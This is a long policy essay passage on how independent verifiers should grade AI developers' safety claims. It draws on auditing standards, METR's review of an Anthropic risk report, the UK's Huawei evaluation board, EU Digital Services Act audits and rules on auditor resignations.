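Dunmore AI claimed that its model succeeded in under 10% of runs, both overall and in each of four families of 50 runs. The model succeeded in 8 of 200 runs (4%), and in no more than 4 of the 50 runs in any family (8%), so the opinion was clean. Slightly different facts would have led to a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion or a disclaimer.

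Suppose all eight successes were in one family. That family's rate is 16%, so the claim is false for that family but holds for the other three and for the overall rate. The Pell Institute should give a qualified opinion, stating that the evidence supports the claim except in one family, where the model succeeded in 16% of runs. The choice of opinion also depends on how much the failed part matters to readers. If that family contained the only attacks on infrastructure, and most readers consulted the claim to learn about those, an adverse opinion would be reasonable.

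For 8 successes in 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 29%. The claim is still false despite this uncertainty, because it describes only what happened in the test. The interval would matter if Dunmore AI had instead claimed that the model's underlying success rate was below 10% in every family, because it includes rates on both sides of 10%. The Pell Institute could then call the claim unproven for this family, but not false. It would still give a qualified opinion, but the reason would be lack of evidence. The claim would hold for the other three families, which had no successes in 50 runs and have intervals that stop at about 7%.

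Now suppose the Pell Institute rescores the runs and finds that Dunmore AI missed 22 successes, which brings the total to 30 of 200, or 15%. This warrants an adverse opinion because the headline figure is wrong and at least one of the four families must have more than the four successes allowed, since otherwise they would total no more than 16. If the 30 are spread evenly, all four families fail. A claim about the underlying rate would fail too, because the confidence interval for the overall rate runs from just over 10% to about 21%.

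If all 30 successes were in one family, the other three would have perfect records, and Dunmore AI would want the Pell Institute to vouch for them. ISA 705 forbids an auditor who gives an adverse opinion on the whole to give a clean opinion on a part in the same report, because the two would contradict each other. With Dunmore AI's permission, the Pell Institute could publish the three counts as facts, but not as a favourable opinion. A developer could avoid this restriction by publishing five separate claims, one for the overall rate and one for each family, and would then have three clean opinions to advertise. The two sides should therefore agree how to divide the claim before anyone sees the results.

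#### Missing logs

Suppose there are still the original eight successes, with no more than four in any family, but Dunmore AI withholds the logs of ten runs that it scored as failures. Even if all ten were really successes, the total would be 18 of 200, or 9%, so the Pell Institute can still confirm the overall rate.

The Pell Institute cannot confirm that every family passes. Four passing families could have at most 16 successes between them, but the worst-case total is 18. However the missing runs are spread, at least one family could therefore have reached five successes, which is a rate of 10% when passing requires less than 10%. At most three families could have done so, because four would need 20 successes. The opinion should normally be qualified for the possible effects of the missing logs. If three families are in doubt, the Institute can confirm only the overall rate and one family,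 and a disclaimer becomes defensible.

There is reason to assume the worst about the ten logs Dunmore AI withheld, even though the Pell Institute has checked the other 190 runs and found them correctly scored. A company that chooses which logs to withhold may choose those of the runs it scored wrongly. If a disk failure had destroyed ten logs at random, the 190 runs would be good evidence about the missing ten. ISA 705 likewise warns auditors that a limit imposed by management may affect their assessment of the risk of fraud.

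Before changing the grade, the auditor has to ask management to lift the limit, raise any refusal with the company's board, and look for another way to get the evidence. The Pell Institute might find records on the target computers that show whether the model copied the file, in which case the missing logs would not count as a limitation. Running the ten tasks again would be a poorer substitute, because a new run cannot show what happened in the original.

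A few missing logs may not matter. If each family had two successes, Dunmore AI could withhold two logs from each, eight in total, and the Pell Institute could still be sure that no family had more than four. Missing logs would more easily undermine a claim about underlying rates. If ten were missing, the worst case would be 18 successes in 200, with a confidence interval from about 5% to 14%, which would put even the overall rate in doubt.

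With 60 logs missing, the worst case is 68 of 200, so the overall rate in the test could be anything from 4% to 34%. With sampling error, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 41%. At least two families, and perhaps all four, could be at 10% or more. Because the whole claim is now in doubt, the Pell Institute should disclaim an opinion. The overall rate would already be in doubt with 12 logs missing, because the worst case would then be exactly 10%.

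| What the Pell Institute finds | Overall rate in the test | Families at 10% or more | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight successes, at most four per family | 4% | None | Clean |
| All eight in one family | 4% | One, at 16% | Qualified, for an error |
| 30 successes after a recount | 15% | At least one | Adverse |
| Logs of 10 reported failures withheld | 4% to 9% | Possibly one to three | Usually qualified, for missing evidence |
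| Logs of 60 reported failures withheld | 4% to 34% | Possibly two to four | Disclaimer |

Under ISA 705, auditors also have grounds for a disclaimer in extremely rare circumstances where they have enough evidence about each of several uncertainties but can't form an opinion because the uncertainties could interact. This may be less rare in AI. For example, Anthropic rests its claim that severe misalignment is very unlikely on four narrower claims. If a single hidden cause could make all four false at once, good evidence for each might still not be enough for the main claim.

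### Why a redaction does not lower the grade

Dunmore AI withheld the missing logs from the Pell Institute, whereas in the original statement it withheld the family counts only from readers. Withholding evidence from the verifier can be a reason to modify an opinion, depending on what the evidence might contain, but redacting it only for readers is not a reason by itself.

The difference between redacted family counts and missing logs matters when a water company is deciding whether to rely on the claim. With the redaction, someone outside Dunmore AI examined all 200 runs and could have refused a clean opinion, whereas nobody outside had checked the 60 runs whose logs were missing. A water company that relied on the claim and then suffered an attack might still find this distinction hard to appreciate, because the damage is the same and it could not check the claim for itself in either case.

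Lowering the grade for every redaction would also make opinions less useful to readers. Verifiers of biological evaluations could hardly ever give a clean opinion, so readers could not tell a developer that had shown its verifier everything from one that had hidden the worst results. A developer that expected a poor grade either way would have less reason to open its logs. A prominent redaction statement better answers the water company's complaint, because it shows the company how much of the opinion it has to take on trust.

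Redaction does affect the grade when it makes the claim false. If Dunmore AI promised to publish all its results and then removed the family counts, the promise would be untrue however good the results were. Similarly, when a company leaves out information it has to disclose, the auditing standard ISA 705 treats the omission as an error in the accounts. The auditor has to describe what is missing and, if practical and legal, include the missing information in the audit report. The standard makes no exception for commercial secrets, which is one reason a verifier should be careful about agreeing to check a claim of completeness.

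### A true conclusion with inadequate support

METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's February Risk Report does not fit any of the four types of opinion, because METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not the argument Anthropic gave for it. Anthropic had concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research.

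Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because its models had saturated most of its autonomy tests. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The result would therefore have been the same whether all 16 employees thought the chance was 40% or 1%.

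Five of the 16 at first gave other answers. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. Four ended up below 50%, and one never answered the question directly. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but noted that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result. The survey's title and opening also told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level.

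METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. A model that did all the engineering and ran all the experiments, while people chose the overall direction, could still speed up AI progress enormously. METR marked this step of the argument "Uncertain".

METR needed evidence from outside Anthropic's report before it could agree that the risk was "very low". It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic also sent private evidence that pointed towards a lower risk, but this wasn't enough without the outside evidence.

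None of the audit grades describes this result well. METR agreed with the claim and had enough evidence to do so, which points to a clean opinion, but a clean opinion would suggest that Anthropic had proved its case. A qualified opinion requires an exception, and METR made none to the conclusion. An adverse opinion would imply that the risk was not very low, and a disclaimer would imply that METR could not tell. The grade also depends on which claim METR was grading, because an adverse opinion would be correct if the claim were instead "our report establishes that the risk is very low".

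Company accounts rarely cause this difficulty, because a company publishes its figures without having to argue for them, and the auditor collects the evidence. American regulators also require auditors of larger listed companies to give a separate opinion on how the company produces its figures, known as its internal controls over financial reporting. A company can therefore get a clean opinion on its accounts and an adverse one on its controls.

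#### Grading the conclusion and the support separately

AI verifiers could do the same, with one grade for the conclusion and another for the developer's support for it:

| Verifier's view of the conclusion | Developer's support | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Adequate | The claim holds, and the developer has shown why |
| Agrees | Inadequate | The claim holds, but the verifier needed other evidence (METR in May 2026) |
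| Disagrees | Adequate | The developer argued well from what it knew, but the verifier has evidence against the claim |
| Disagrees | Inadequate | The claim is wrong, and the developer's case for it was weak anyway |
| Cannot say | Inadequate | The developer has not made its case, and nobody else has settled the question |

Either grade could have a stated exception, as a qualified opinion does. The grade for support should cover the developer's whole case, including anything the developer showed the verifier in confidence. Otherwise, redactions would still lower the grade. The verifier can state separately how much of the case readers can see. For METR's May review, the grade would be "inadequate" whether it covered the whole case or only the part readers can see.

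METR already works in much this way. It rated five of Anthropic's claims on whether it agreed with them, whether the reasoning was rigorous and whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly. But its scale can never give the worst mark to a very bad argument for a true conclusion, because METR calls an issue "critical" only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion. METR wrote that without the outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more, and would have marked some issues critical if the answers had fallen short. Its marks for Anthropic's reasoning therefore depended partly on evidence that Anthropic had not used. A verifier should grade the support for a claim as if such evidence did not exist.

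A regulator could not reasonably ignore the second grade, for support, because it gives some indication of how well the developer's method will work next time. An insurer covering only Opus 4.6 could ignore it. A developer most needs a sound argument that a model is safe before release, when nobody has months of experience with it. If Anthropic relied on the same kind of survey for a much stronger model, METR might have no other evidence.

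The two grades can also change independently. METR originally marked Anthropic's presentation down for miscounting the missing answer, but raised that mark to "Sufficient" in its updated review, which assumed a correction. Its marks for the reasoning behind the main claim did not change, because rewording could not improve the options the 16 employees had been given.

A developer such as Anthropic will prefer to quote only the grade for the conclusion. The verifier can make this harder by grading the conclusion and the evidence in the same sentence, as METR did when it agreed about the risk but called the evidence "inadequate to establish this".

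### "Limited assurance" on Huawei's equipment

For three years a British board graded the security of telephone equipment using its own wording. Huawei, a Chinese company, supplied much of the equipment in Britain's networks, and the government worried about the risk to national security. Under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in 2010. Huawei owned the centre, but the centre's staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. They examined Huawei's source code for weaknesses. From 2014 the oversight board reported on the centre every year. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired the board, and its members included telephone companies and senior Huawei executives.

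In its 2017 report, *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre*, the board concluded that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated", which amounted to a clean opinion. In *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018), the board could give "only limited assurance" that the risks had been sufficiently mitigated.

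One reason was that the centre could not show that the source code it had read was the code running in British networks. Software turns source code into a binary, the file that a machine executes, and Huawei could not reliably produce the same binary twice from the same source code. An AI verifier has the same problem if it tests one version of a model and cannot confirm that the developer released that version. The board was also worried that some products depended on outside software whose long-term support would end in 2020, often before the products were due for retirement.

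Accountants use "limited assurance" when the verifier agrees to do less work, but the board used it after the centre had done plenty of work and found problems. By the accountants' criteria, being unable to trace the code points towards a disclaimer, because the fault appeared in every product line that Huawei checked. In its *Annual Report 2019*, the board kept the same grade but stressed "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering, which sounds more like an adverse opinion. By the *Annual Report 2020*, the centre had matched the binaries to the source code for eight product builds, but the code was still poor. The problem had shifted from missing evidence towards known faults, yet the grade stayed the same. The board had to explain that "limited assurance" did not mean that the networks were more vulnerable than the year before.

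Readers could follow this shift because the board published far more than a grade. In 2019 it explained that it had to include technical detail to justify lowering the level of assurance. Each year it decided that it did not need a confidential annex. The underlying audit reports were confidential, and the centre gave details of individual flaws to those who had to deal with them. In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the operators, while the public learned their approximate number and types. In 2019 one flaw was serious enough that the centre delayed giving even Huawei the full details, so that Britain could first assess and reduce the danger.

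The members approved each of these reports unanimously, so Huawei's executives had agreed to the poor grade. Their agreement makes the grade more credible, because they had a strong reason to object if they thought the evidence was weak.

#### What operators and the government did next

Operators did not always wait for a good result. The board noted in 2018 that one operator had installed a text-messaging system despite the problems the centre had found, expecting to upgrade it later, but hadn't yet. Operators did act on specific dangers. In 2019 they took what the board called "extraordinary action" to reduce the risk from critical flaws in broadband equipment. Huawei fixed those flaws but introduced another major one, and the NCSC made it rewrite the code.

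Operators and Huawei also worked through the circuit boards that ran an outdated operating system. According to the *Annual Report 2021*, they had dealt with 17% of them by the end of 2019 and another 35% during 2020, while 23% reached the end of their supported life. To do this, they needed to know which boards had the problem, and they could not have learned that from the words "limited assurance" alone.

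The effect on government policy is harder to see. In January 2020, after two reports of limited assurance, the government still decided to let Huawei play a limited part in Britain's 5G networks, on conditions that included the centre's continued work. It reversed the decision in July. The law firm Baker McKenzie reports that the government banned new Huawei equipment for 5G networks from the end of 2020 and ordered the removal of existing equipment by the end of 2027.

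The oversight board had no input into either decision, so the ban cannot be credited to its grade. The government was responding to American sanctions imposed in May 2020, which the NCSC feared would stop it and the centre from providing enough assurance about some products. Segal, of the Council on Foreign Relations, also cites American pressure, the pandemic and China's crackdown in Hong Kong. The NCSC had been willing to manage equipment with known defects because the centre understood them fairly well, but it advised operators to stop buying some products once it expected to be less able to check them.

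The board dropped the phrase "limited assurance" in 2021, although it found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software that year. According to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*, the government then stopped publishing the annual report, so the public no longer received a grade or the reasons for it.

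## Graded audits of online platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

While Britain stopped publishing its grades for Huawei, the European Union began requiring the largest online platforms and search engines to publish annual audit grades. The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how platforms moderate content, design their pages, show advertisements and handle risks to society. Article 37 requires every platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act and gives a grade of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

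The company must publish the report within three months of receiving it. Article 42 lets the company first remove confidential information and anything that could endanger the service's security, public security or users. The complete version goes to a national regulator and to the European Commission, which enforces the Act against these companies. Among technology laws, the Act offers the closest parallel to a public opinion on confidential evidence.

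### From single duties to an overall grade

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires the auditor to grade compliance with each duty separately and to reach reasonable assurance, which it defines as "high but not absolute". "Positive with comments" still means the company complied, but the auditor has remarks on the benchmarks the company uses or suggests improvements that would not change the conclusion. "Negative" means the company did not comply. One negative grade makes the overall grade negative.

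Accountants would often give a qualified opinion in that situation. The EU scale has no such grade, so a platform that broke one rule gets the same overall result as one that broke fifty. The scale also has no disclaimer of opinion. An auditor that cannot reach a conclusion has to explain why, but the regulation provides no grade for this and no rule for how it affects the overall grade.

A rough calculation shows how harsh the overall rule is. If a platform had 75 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each, its chance of avoiding a negative overall grade would be 0.94^75, or about 1%. Real failures cluster in badly run companies, so more platforms than that should avoid one, but not many.

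### Results of the first two rounds

When the European Commission proposed the rules, it said that the published reports would give the public a basis for comparison. The overall grades have provided very little, because most of them are negative. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), 16 of the 19 services audited in 2024 got a negative overall grade, as did 19 of 23 in 2025. Of the other four in 2025, the pornography site Stripchat got a positive grade, Snapchat got a positive grade with comments, and Facebook and Instagram got no overall grade from their auditors. KPMG has an interest in the subject because it audits TikTok.

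The grades for single duties are more informative. Between the two rounds, the share of positive grades rose from 72% to 79%, positive with comments fell from 17% to 15%, and negative fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG's figures for 2025 also vary greatly from one duty to another:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the authorities a point of contact | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
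| Keep the documents behind the risk assessment | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Tell people promptly what happened to content they reported | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Assess risks to society diligently | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Take effective measures against those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Auditors can test the third duty by checking whether and when the platform replied to a sample of user reports. They often found that platforms had failed this duty. On the two risk duties, they seldom gave a negative grade or a positive one without comments. KPMG thinks the many comments reflect how broad and subjective those duties are.

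Companies have to answer the auditor's recommendations in a second public document, the audit implementation report. Some answers are brief. When BDO audited X (formerly Twitter) in 2025, it attached comments to its grade for the duty on out-of-court dispute settlement. X (2025) replied that it had nothing to do because BDO had recommended no measures. Across the industry, KPMG found short-term fixes for problems with handling reported content but little evidence that the fixes lasted. Negative grades for telling people about decisions rose from 15% to 43%, and there were no longer any for recommender systems, which choose what users see.

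An improved grade does not always mean that the company improved. In 2024, the consulting firm FTI gave X negative grades on nine duties. A year later, BDO passed X on six of them and reached no conclusion on the other three. X may have improved on those six, or BDO may have been easier to satisfy. To find out, a reader would have to compare what the two firms tested.

### Similar situations, different grades

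The firms disagreed most visibly about duties that the Commission was already investigating. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, reports that EY skipped 14 duties in its 2024 audit of Facebook, and KPMG skipped several for TikTok. EY argued that it could not get enough evidence to reach a conclusion because the investigations might produce contrary evidence. It also wrote that Facebook's owner, Meta, had cooperated fully and had not limited EY's work.

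Holznagel replies that nothing in Article 37 lets an auditor skip a duty under investigation, and that audits matter most for those duties. EY's argument would also apply to any audit, because someone might always find contrary evidence afterwards. An auditor understandably fears passing a company that the regulator then fines, but it could address that risk by testing more thoroughly and explaining its doubts. FTI audited X's two main risk duties during an investigation and found failings in both.

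BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) contains no conclusion on ten duties under investigation. BDO agreed with EY on how to treat such gaps and graded X "Negative (Qualified)" overall, though it wrote that X would otherwise have earned "positive with comments." The auditors of Facebook and Instagram also lacked conclusions on some duties, but they gave no overall grade. Anyone comparing the results would think that X had done worse, when the auditors had only treated the missing conclusions differently. BDO's choice also fits the regulation poorly, because a negative grade requires a finding that the company broke a rule, and BDO had made no such finding.

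FTI treated missing evidence inconsistently in its 2024 report on X, *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)*. It recorded "No Conclusion" where it could not get enough evidence on how X handled users' reports of illegal content, but gave a negative grade partly because X did not hand over its analysis of what matters most in its recommender systems.

On a third duty, FTI gave a positive grade despite a serious gap in its evidence. The DSA forbids platforms from targeting advertisements based on sensitive personal data, such as religion or health. X blocks certain terms to prevent this, but it called the list legally privileged and showed FTI only a small sample. FTI also cut back its testing because X's experts were unavailable. It still reported a "high level of assurance". An accountant following ISA 705 would have had to consider a qualified opinion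 or a disclaimer of opinion.

Some companies and auditors have added grades of their own. In its list of the duties that YouTube met in 2024, Google (2024) used the label "Partial compliance (negative – except for)", which is close to a qualified opinion. KPMG found auditors using other subcategories, such as one for problems the company had fixed during the year. With these additions, readers learn more about each platform, but the platforms are harder to compare.

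### Who decides what compliance means

The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, so an auditor has to decide what counts as frequent. Holznagel found that EY copied the text of the law into its audit criteria for Facebook and added Meta's own definitions where they existed. Under Meta's definition, users are first suspended after seven violations in a year, for 24 hours. Holznagel found no instance where EY gave its own interpretation of the law or called Meta's inadequate.

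EY and Meta had agreed that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. Readers can see this because the regulation makes auditors attach their contract to the report. The regulation also encourages auditors to avoid legal interpretation by directing them to base their criteria on the company's benchmarks. Holznagel argues that this can only mean using the company's measurements, because otherwise the auditor would be checking whether the company obeys its own reading of the law.

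Under the Act, Facebook and Instagram must offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Campaigners had complained that both platforms offered such a feed but did not keep the setting, so users had to choose it again. EY raised no problem in its audit, but it had never asked whether the law requires the platforms to keep the user's choice.

An audit of an AI developer could easily have a similar weakness. If Dunmore AI could define a successful attack as one that takes less than ten minutes, the Pell Institute could count every run correctly and still issue a clean opinion that gave readers little assurance. Someone other than the developer should set the criteria, or the verifier should at least say whether it thinks they are reasonable.

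EY, KPMG and Deloitte also stated near the front of their reports that they gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the platforms' algorithms. A reader who skipped to the grades would have missed this disclaimer. Holznagel calls it a white flag, since many of the risks that the DSA addresses come from recommender systems.

### What companies may remove from the public version

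The European Commission's *Q&A on risk assessment reports, audit reports and audit implementation reports* treats information as confidential only if few people know it, publishing it could cause serious harm, and the interest in keeping it secret deserves protection when weighed against the public's interest in reading it. Companies should redact the reports only in exceptional cases and justify each redaction separately to the regulators. An unjustified redaction may break the law. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, that it checks the public versions for excessive redaction.

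This system is much better than the one METR worked under in November 2026, because the Commission can act against a company that redacts too much. However, the company sends its reasons for redacting only to the regulators, and Article 42 does not require anyone to tell the public whether the redacted passages mattered to the auditor's conclusion. METR did tell the public this in its own case.

In the public version of X's 2024 audit, the list of evidence FTI relied on is blank in many sections. FTI also recommended that X tell its users which criteria most influence one stage of its recommender system, and wrote out what X should say. The public version includes this recommendation but leaves the list of criteria blank.

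The regulation requires auditors to attach proof of their expertise. FTI withheld its own because anyone might read it, and offered to share it in confidence on request. Withholding this proof is a poor choice when readers also cannot see the evidence.

The law requires X to publish BDO's audit report, but BDO wrote that only X and the regulators should use it, and that BDO accepted responsibility only to X. Auditors include such terms to limit their liability. An AI verifier that used them would be telling insurers and legislators not to rely on an opinion published largely for their benefit.

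The public may also wait a long time. In September 2023 someone asked the Commission for X's risk assessment. The Commission refused because it was investigating X, and the public saw no version until X published one 14 months later. The Commission defended such delays to the Ombudsman, arguing in part that early publication could discourage companies from including information in reports to regulators.

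### X's grades and the Commission's fine

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, summarises the breaches. Since two firms had audited X on the same duties, their grades can be compared with the Commission's findings:

| What the Commission found | FTI's grade, 2024 | BDO's grade, 2025 |
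|---|---|---|
| The blue tick, which anyone can buy, deceives users | Negative | No conclusion |
| The public archive of advertisements is not transparent or reliably accessible | Positive for its contents; positive with comments for the other two duties | No conclusion |
| X failed to give researchers proper access to public data | Positive | No conclusion |

FTI got the first one right, but apparently for a different reason from the Commission's. In its summary, FTI criticised X for having no established process to detect manipulative design, and did not mention the blue tick. SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that the Commission objected to X selling "verified" status without meaningfully checking who the buyers were. Someone could have discovered this lack of checks by buying a blue tick.

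FTI concluded that X's archive held all the required information, but KPMG reports that the Commission fined X because essential data were missing and access was obstructed. FTI did hint at problems in its comments, where it called the archive's search and storage impractical for users. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* says that researchers could no longer get X's data independently and that X's procedure for giving them access was full of obstacles, which they could not have learned from FTI's positive grade.

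This evidence comes from one company and one auditor, and the Commission could be wrong on some points. FTI's eight other negative grades may also have been correct, because the decision did not cover those duties. But a reader would have learned little from FTI's grades, and nothing from BDO's, about the duties the decision did cover. BDO's blanks showed only which duties the Commission was investigating, and the Commission had already announced that.

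### Legal duties and claims about risk

Even when the subject is risk, DSA auditors mostly check whether a platform has met its legal duties, not whether a claim about what could happen is true. A platform complies with Article 34 if it assesses its risks diligently, even if it reaches the wrong answer or correctly concludes that the risks are high. A positive grade for that duty therefore does not mean that the platform is safe.

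An audit opinion on Article 35 comes closer to a claim about risk, because the article requires effective mitigation measures and the delegated regulation requires auditors to compare the risks before and after the company took those measures. Most auditors have still checked only procedure. For YouTube's risk assessment, EY inspected the scoring criteria and the reasons for each score, but Holznagel found no sign that it had questioned the criteria or judged the risks for itself.

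AI developers' claims divide in the same way. "We tested the model for biological risks before release, as our policy requires" is a claim about a duty, and an auditor can check it from records. Checking "The model poses little biological risk" requires an expert who can judge whether the tests would have detected the danger. The auditors that the White House accord calls for would assess whether a company's internal controls work, so most of their opinions would be about duties. A company could therefore earn positive grades for following an inadequate safety policy.

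An AI law modelled on Article 37 should therefore require separate grades for the two kinds of claim and drop the overall grade. It should keep the rule that regulators get the complete report and a reason for every redaction in the public version, and add a public statement of whether the redactions mattered. It should also include a separate grade for "no conclusion", which auditors should not be allowed to give merely because a regulator is investigating.

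## What to do when no opinion can be given

An auditor under the Digital Services Act that cannot reach a conclusion still has to file a report, with a gap where the grade should be. No law makes an AI verifier file anything, so it could simply leave. Suppose Dunmore AI withholds the logs of 60 runs and turns down every request for them. The Pell Institute can't confirm the claim, but it knows that Dunmore AI refused, and it may have seen other things that worry it. It has seven options, listed here roughly from the mildest to the most drastic:

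| Option | What outsiders learn | What it costs the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Press for the evidence | Nothing yet | Time and some goodwill |
| Go to the developer's board | Nothing, unless the board acts publicly | The trust of the managers it deals with every day |
| Publish a disclaimer | Nobody has confirmed the claim, and why | Probably any future work for this developer |
| Record a dissent | The verifier's own staff disagree, and about what | A less authoritative result |
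| Resign silently | Nothing, or only that the work stopped | Its access, and any influence over what happens next |
| Resign with a statement | Something went wrong, and perhaps what kind of thing | Its access, and possibly a lawsuit |
| Report to an authority | Nothing, unless the authority acts | Legal risk, and the trust of other developers |

Pressing for the evidence and going to the board come first because either could still lead to an opinion. Directors may not know that their managers refused to share the evidence. But the Pell Institute should set a deadline, or Dunmore AI can keep it waiting until the claim no longer matters. A dissent is for cases where the verifier's staff have the evidence but disagree about it. A report to an authority can accompany any of the other options.

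The hardest choice is between disclaiming an opinion and resigning. Under ISA 705, if management's refusal leaves a pervasive gap in the evidence, the auditor should resign where that is practicable and legal, and disclaim an opinion only if it isn't. An AI verifier should usually disclaim instead of resigning. When an auditor resigns, someone must by law explain the departure publicly, but no one has to explain an AI verifier's departure. If the Pell Institute resigned, Dunmore AI could hire a less demanding replacement, and neither the replacement nor the public would know why the institute had left.

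### The rules that make auditors' exits informative

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, requires a listed company to announce a change of auditor under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, normally within four business days. According to *Down for the Account*, a guide by the law firm Sidley, the company must state whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand for reappointment or was dismissed, and whether either of its last two annual reports contained an adverse opinion or certain other reservations. It must also disclose serious disagreements with the auditor and "reportable events", such as the auditor warning that it can no longer rely on what management says.

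A company may be tempted to describe the split in its own favour, so the rules let the auditor respond. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the company has to show the auditor what it is filing and ask for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees. It must publish that letter within two days of receiving it. If the auditor declines to write one, the company should disclose that too, according to SEC guidance (2008). Stachnik (2003) noted in *Report of Changes in Independent Accountants* that auditors also had to write to the SEC's chief accountant when they left. A company therefore could not hide a departure by failing to file.

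These rules have a large gap. A company must disclose disagreements and reportable events, but if there were none, it does not have to give any reason for a resignation.

Under Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, an auditor who finds signs of an illegal act must tell management and make sure the audit committee knows. If the act is material, the company does not correct it, and the auditor expects to have to resign or change its usual report, the auditor must report its conclusions to the full board. The board then has one business day to inform the SEC and send the auditor proof. If no proof arrives, the auditor has one more business day to give the SEC its report to the board, even if it resigns. Private parties cannot sue the auditor over what it wrote in that report. The SEC is informed, but the public may learn nothing.

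In Britain the auditor writes the explanation. Section 519 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires the departing auditor of a public interest company, which includes any listed company, to give the company a statement of its reasons, whatever they are, long known to lawyers as the statement of circumstances. The company then has 14 days to send the statement to everyone entitled to its accounts or to ask a court for permission not to, according to the text published by Better Regulation, a legal information service. The court can give permission if the auditor is using the statement to spread defamatory material needlessly. If the auditor hears of no court application within 21 days, it has another week to send a copy to the registrar of companies, where anyone can read it. The auditor must also send a copy to the audit regulator, and failing to do so is a criminal offence.

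The British rule is better for readers because an auditor of a public interest company cannot leave without giving a reason. The rule is weaker for other companies, since a private company's auditor doesn't have to give a statement if it leaves at the end of its term. Even compulsory statements can be uninformative, and the accountants' institute ICAEW has published advice on improving them, *Driving more informative auditor resignation statements*.

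### What share prices reveal about resignations

Researchers have used share prices to test whether investors learn anything from auditor resignations, as they did with Britain's expanded audit reports. They measure the abnormal return, the difference between the actual change in a share's price and the change expected from the market as a whole. In a 1997 research note in an American Accounting Association journal, Wells and Loudder found that prices fell when auditors resigned. Shu (2000), in *Auditor resignations*, also found a fall, and its size depended on the risk of litigation. Auditors were also more likely to resign from clients whose legal exposure had grown. Some of the fall may therefore reflect investors' fear of lawsuits rather than anything they inferred about the accounts.

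Later work suggests that most of the news in an auditor's resignation comes from the explanation. *Do auditor resignations reduce uncertainty about the quality of firms' financial reporting?* covers 109 resignations between 1994 and 1998. In about a quarter of them, the company disclosed a disagreement over accounting or weak internal controls, and its shares fell. The other three quarters were unexplained, and the researchers found no effect. This fits the earlier results, because a large fall in a quarter of cases is enough to lower the average for all of them.

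The finding of "no effect" needs some caution because the sample is small. If the abnormal returns of such companies typically vary by 10 percentage points, an average over about 80 of them is uncertain by about two points in either direction, so an unexplained resignation could still be mildly bad news.

*Market reactions to disclosure of reportable events* uses a larger sample of 1,264 auditor changes from 1993 to 1996, including 118 companies that disclosed reportable events. Abnormal returns around those disclosures averaged -2.75% over three days and -5.53% over seven. The result held after the researchers controlled for whether the auditor had resigned or disclosed a disagreement.

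A company's reasons for changing auditors also affected how much investors trusted its figures afterwards. *Market Response to Earnings Surprises Conditional on Reasons for an Auditor Change* examined 802 changes and found that share prices responded less to an unexpected profit or loss of a given size if the company had changed auditors over a disagreement or fees, and more if it had changed to get better service.

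Measuring share prices over a short window can miss part of the reaction. Choi, Mande and Son (2019), in *How do investors react to auditor resignations?*, found that prices started falling 60 days before the announcement and kept falling for at least 30 days after it. The early fall could mean that word leaked, or that auditors tend to resign from companies already in trouble, in which case the resignation did not cause much of the decline.

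An AI verifier that leaves should therefore give a reason. If it leaves without one, it may lose its access while outsiders learn almost nothing. Most AI claims also have no share price attached, so nobody could measure whether outsiders had noticed the departure.

### Noisy withdrawal by lawyers

Lawyers face a harder version of the problem because they owe their clients a much stricter duty of secrecy. The American Bar Association's model rules of professional conduct forbid a lawyer from helping a client commit fraud, and require the lawyer to withdraw if continuing to represent the client would mean doing so. But lenders may still be relying on a letter that the lawyer wrote before discovering the fraud. The model rules therefore recognise that a lawyer may sometimes have to make a "noisy withdrawal", which means announcing the withdrawal and disowning the letter without revealing what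 the client did.

Leaving quietly is not enough, as an American fraud shows. In 1980 the law firm Singer Hutner resigned as counsel to OPM Leasing, a computer-leasing company, after learning that OPM had used false documents to obtain loans. The firm did not tell OPM's new lawyers why it had resigned, and OPM went on to obtain more fraudulent loans.

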